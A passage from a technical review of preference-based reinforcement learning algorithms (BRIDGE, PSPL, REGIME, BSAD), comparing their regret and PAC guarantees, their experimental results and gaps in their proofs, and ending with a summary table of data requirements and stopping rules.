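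The detailed theorem in the paper's appendix is weaker than the headline version because its logarithm contains T/√(N^E γ_min) in place of T/N^E. With 1,000 rounds and γ_min = 1, reducing this ratio to 0.1 requires 100 million demonstrations, compared with 10,000 in the headline version. When demonstrations are plentiful, the average regret then falls only like (N^E)^(−1/4). Part of this looks repairable, because the proof bounds a squared difference in features by the radius of the ball when it could use the square of the radius. Another term of order √T/(N^E)^(1/4) would remain. For known transitions, the appendix's claim that the regret can stay constant as T grows relies on a proof that drops a factor of √T between two lines. Restoring the factor gives √T × √log(1 + T/N^E), which agrees with the main theorem.

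If the expert is not optimal, more demonstrations can lead to a worse result. The ball around the cloned policy shrinks until it excludes better policies, and no comparison can restore them.

### BRIDGE in practice

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE in four simulated environments against behaviour cloning and their own implementation of the preference-only method of Pacchiano and colleagues.

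| Environment | Task | Demonstrations | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarMDP | Move between 5 states, with actions that fail 30% of the time | 2 | 8 |
| Gridworld | Reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid and avoid penalties | 10 | 10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target | 20 | 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward on four legs without flipping over | 30 | 100 |

Averaged over 20 runs, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than both baselines in all four. The team computed this regret from the policy that each algorithm currently ranked best, not from the pair it played, so the results are closer to best-policy identification than the theorem is.

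With so few demonstrations, the proved radius would have excluded no policies, so the experiments must have used a much smaller one. On Reacher, a large radius made BRIDGE perform like the preference-only baseline. A smaller radius helped until it began to exclude the good policies, after which the regret stayed high. Without access to the true reward, a user would have no obvious way to find the right radius.

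The filter removed far fewer policies when the demonstrations were noisy. On Gridworld with clean data, 99.9% of policies passed it after 10 demonstrations and 8% after 1,000. When the team replaced each expert action with a random one 10% of the time, 66% still passed after 1,000 demonstrations. With 20% noise, 95% passed.

The choice of features also mattered on Reacher, where learning was fastest with features built to approximate the true reward. Generic features, such as the average state and action, cannot represent the part of that reward that penalises the square of the action's size. Some policies with different rewards then have identical features, so the learner cannot tell them apart with any number of comparisons.

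The experiments provide less evidence on how to choose pairs. In the two continuous tasks, the team tried three rules, including choosing the most uncertain pair, and found similar performance. It settled on comparing the policy currently ranked best with a random candidate. The simulated annotator in these tasks always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, so its answers contained no noise. On Gridworld, the baseline also had some help from the demonstrations, because its 1,000 candidates included the fewer than 50 policies that had passed BRIDGE's filter, with random policies making up the rest. BRIDGE's measured advantage therefore comes mainly from discarding bad candidates in advance.

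### Starting from old comparisons

Many projects have a set of past comparisons but no demonstrations. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study a learner that starts with such a set and then requests more comparisons. The rater who produced the set may misjudge the reward weights, with a random error of standard deviation 1/k in each weight, and may also answer carelessly. A number β, which multiplies the difference in returns inside the sigmoid, controls how careful the rater is. When β = 0 the answers are coin flips, and when β is large the rater almost always picks the trajectory that looks better to them.

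The algorithm, PSPL, keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and another over possible transitions, and updates both on the old data. In each online episode it does the following:

1. It draws two complete guesses of the rewards and transitions from these distributions.
2. It computes the best policy for each guess.
3. It plays one trajectory with each policy and asks the rater which is better.
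4. It updates the distributions.

If the data already determine the best policy, the two draws nearly always lead to the same policy. If the learner is unsure whether jumping beats walking, jumping will often be best under one draw and walking under the other, and the rater compares these two. The learner therefore gets informative pairs without searching over all pairs of policies. After T episodes, it returns the best policy for the most probable rewards and transitions.

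The theorem for PSPL bounds the simple regret after T episodes by order √(δ₂S²AH³/T), up to logarithmic factors. The term δ₂ measures how likely the old data are to mislead the learner, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of old comparisons. For example, suppose a problem has 10 states (S), 4 actions (A) and 5 steps (H), the regret tolerance is 0.05, and the rater errs on at most 20% of pairs. Ignoring constants, the bound on the number of episodes is about 20 million when δ₂ = 1 and about 55 with 100 old comparisons.

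A saving this large is not credible in general, because the formula for δ₂ includes neither the size of the environment nor any measure of which trajectories the rater compared. If none of the old pairs includes a jump, the learner cannot find out from them how good jumping is, however many pairs there are, and a few new episodes may not be enough either. Agnihotri and colleagues write that the rater's error probability accounts for poor coverage, but an accurate rater can still have seen only a narrow set of trajectories. The result can therefore hold only when the old data cover the optimal policy and its main alternatives.

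The experiments used an approximate version of PSPL that refits the model on randomly reweighted data instead of computing the exact distributions. They tested it on RiverSwim, a chain of states with the large reward upstream, and on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Regret fell as the rater became more knowledgeable or more careful, and as the old dataset grew. PSPL had lower regret than the method of Pacchiano and colleagues and than an earlier posterior-sampling method. The method of Pacchiano and colleagues received none of the old data, so only the comparison with the posterior-sampling method separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of that data. PSPL needs β and k as inputs, although the paper gives a way to estimate them.

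For image generation, the team used a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture over many steps, and treated each run as a trajectory. They started from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between two images. The example pictures from PSPL scored higher on a learned reward than those from the posterior-sampling baseline.

### Exploring first and asking afterwards

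A learner can choose its pairs carefully without keeping an annotator waiting. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two activities in an algorithm called REGIME:

1. The learner explores without rewards until it can predict the average features of every policy.
2. It chooses N^RM pairs of policies one after another. Each time it takes the pair whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered.
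3. It plays every pair and sends all the trajectories to annotators in one batch.
4. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood and plans with the estimated transitions.

The choice of pairs depends on the transitions but not on any answer, so many people can label the batch in parallel. The same trajectories can also be used for several different rewards. The robot's learner would soon pick a pair in which one policy jumps, because its earlier comparisons would give no information about the value of jumping.

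REGIME returns a policy within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. It needs on the order of ζ²B²R⁴H⁵d² log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where R and B bound the lengths of the feature and weight vectors at each step, and d is the number of features per step. In a finite MDP, d = SA, R = 1 and B² = SA, which gives ζ²H⁵S³A³/ε². *Demonstration-Regularized RL* requires only on the order of ζSA/ε comparisons.

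The difference gives some idea of how many comparisons demonstrations save. Without an expert, the comparisons must cover every direction in which two policies might differ, since any of them might matter for the best policy, whereas with a good expert they must cover only behaviour close to the expert's. Part of the difference probably comes from the proofs, however, and the smaller number applies only when there are enough demonstrations for cloning to come close to the optimum.

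Pairs chosen to differ as much as possible may also have returns that are far apart. The sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry model is flat there, so each answer provides little information. To avoid the dependence on the largest possible return, Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state. The number of comparisons needed then depends on how much value a single action can lose when play is otherwise optimal, which is often far less than the return of a whole episode.

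*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) also starts with reward-free exploration, then uses questions about the explored region. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) keeps the annotator involved during training, but always compares the learner's trajectories with those of a fixed baseline policy. It counts comparisons separately from episodes to show that comparisons can be a small fraction of the total. A cloned policy would be a natural baseline, although the paper's guarantees do not rely on demonstrations.

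### Identifying the best action without a reward estimate

All the methods above estimate a reward. BSAD, from Zhang, Wei and Ying's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), instead finds the best action in each state directly. Starting at the last step, it compares pairs of actions in each state until it has high confidence that one is better than every other. Once it has found the best action in every state at that step, it moves back one step and repeats the process, using the actions it has already found for the rest of the episode. It explores without rewards to reach the states it needs.

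Luck can make the better policy lose most comparisons. Suppose that walking gives a reward of 0.3 per step, so that walking and then running returns 1.3. Always running returns 2 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise, so its value is 1.4 and it is the better policy. But an annotator who always picks the higher return will prefer it only 40% of the time, and BSAD would discard it. A learner that fits a reward avoids this problem because it combines the reward with the transition probabilities before ranking the policies.

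BSAD solves the problem by having the annotator compare the average returns of two batches of M trajectories. In the example, always running is preferred 62% of the time with M = 10 and more than 97% with M = 100. In general, M must be of order D²/Δ², where D is the largest possible return and Δ is the smallest loss in value from any suboptimal action.

BSAD stops by itself once it has a winner at the first step, and it returns the exact optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, up to a constant factor in δ. With M of this size, the number of episodes is at most of order

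SA³H³D² log(1/δ) / (Δ² p²)

where p is the probability of reaching the hardest state under the policy that reaches it most often. Easy environments, with large gaps and accessible states, therefore take fewer episodes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is almost no harder than learning from rewards.

That conclusion depends on how much the annotator can do. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps, D = 5, Δ = 0.05 and p = 1, the bound is 800 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 2 million for BPI with observed rewards at a tolerance of 0.05. The annotator would give only about 40,000 answers, but for each would have to compare the average quality of two batches of 10,000 trajectories each without error.

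The learner also has to choose the batch size M without knowing Δ. In an experiment with a two-step environment, BSAD chose the wrong policy when M was 2 or 4 and the right one when M was larger. The stopping rule cannot detect this mistake, because the wrong action does win most comparisons when batches are small. With a suitable M, BSAD learned about as fast as Q-learning with observed rewards, and faster than the preference methods that estimate a reward.

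### From regret to a guarantee for one policy

BRIDGE and the method of Pacchiano and colleagues have regret bounds, but best-policy identification requires one good policy at the end. A high-probability regret bound guarantees such a policy if the learner returns a mixture of the policies it has played, as LSVI-UCB-Ent does. If the regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the mixture is within C/√T of optimal. Fixing T = C²/ε² in advance therefore gives an (ε, δ)-PAC guarantee.

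The mixture is particularly convenient with comparisons, because the repetition method for ordinary BPI tests its candidates using observed returns. Single comparisons can't replace those returns because they can favour a lucky policy over a better one, as happens in BSAD with small batches.

To stop early, the learner needs a bound on its shortfall that it can compute from its own data. Pacchiano and colleagues' method already contains one, although the paper doesn't use it to stop early. When the transitions are known, no candidate is further from optimal than twice the largest u_t, so the learner could stop once the largest u_t falls to ε/2 and return any candidate. The bound holds in all rounds at once, so checking it repeatedly doesn't invalidate it. The uncertainties add up to order ζd√T, so the learner would stop within about ζ²d²/ε² rounds, the same number as before, and sooner if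 the candidates became similar early. With unknown transitions, the stopping rule would also have to include the bonuses for uncertain transitions.

The same rule would work for BRIDGE under its assumptions and would guarantee a policy close to the best one in the ball. The best policy in the ball is the best overall only if the expert is optimal and the radius is large enough. In their experiments, Macuglia and colleagues treat BRIDGE as converged when a single candidate remains. This rule is stricter and might never be met if two policies are equally good.

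Converting a PAC guarantee into a regret bound is simpler. Zhang and colleagues run BSAD with δ = 1/T and then play the policy it returns for the remaining rounds. BSAD returns a wrong policy with probability of order 1/T, and playing that policy adds regret of at most order T, so mistakes add only a constant to the expected regret. The exploration phase adds order log T.

| Method | Data at the start | Guarantee | When it stops |
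|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | None | Regret of order √T | After T rounds |
| BRIDGE | Demonstrations from an optimal expert | Regret of order √T, lower with more demonstrations | After T rounds |
| PSPL | Old comparisons | Simple regret, given a prior | After T episodes |
| REGIME | None | (ε, δ)-PAC | After a number of comparisons fixed in advance |
| BSAD | None | Exact optimum with high probability | When every state has a winner |
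| *Demonstration-Regularized RL* | Demonstrations and one batch of comparisons | (ε, δ)-PAC | When the gap bound for the estimated reward is small |

None of these methods combines demonstrations, comparisons chosen during learning and a proved stopping rule. BRIDGE with the rule above would come closest, but its regret bound gives no reason to expect that it would need fewer samples than cloning when the expert is optimal. If the expert is good but not optimal, the ball would also have to be wide enough to contain better policies, and its width would have to be set without knowing how far the expert falls short of optimal.
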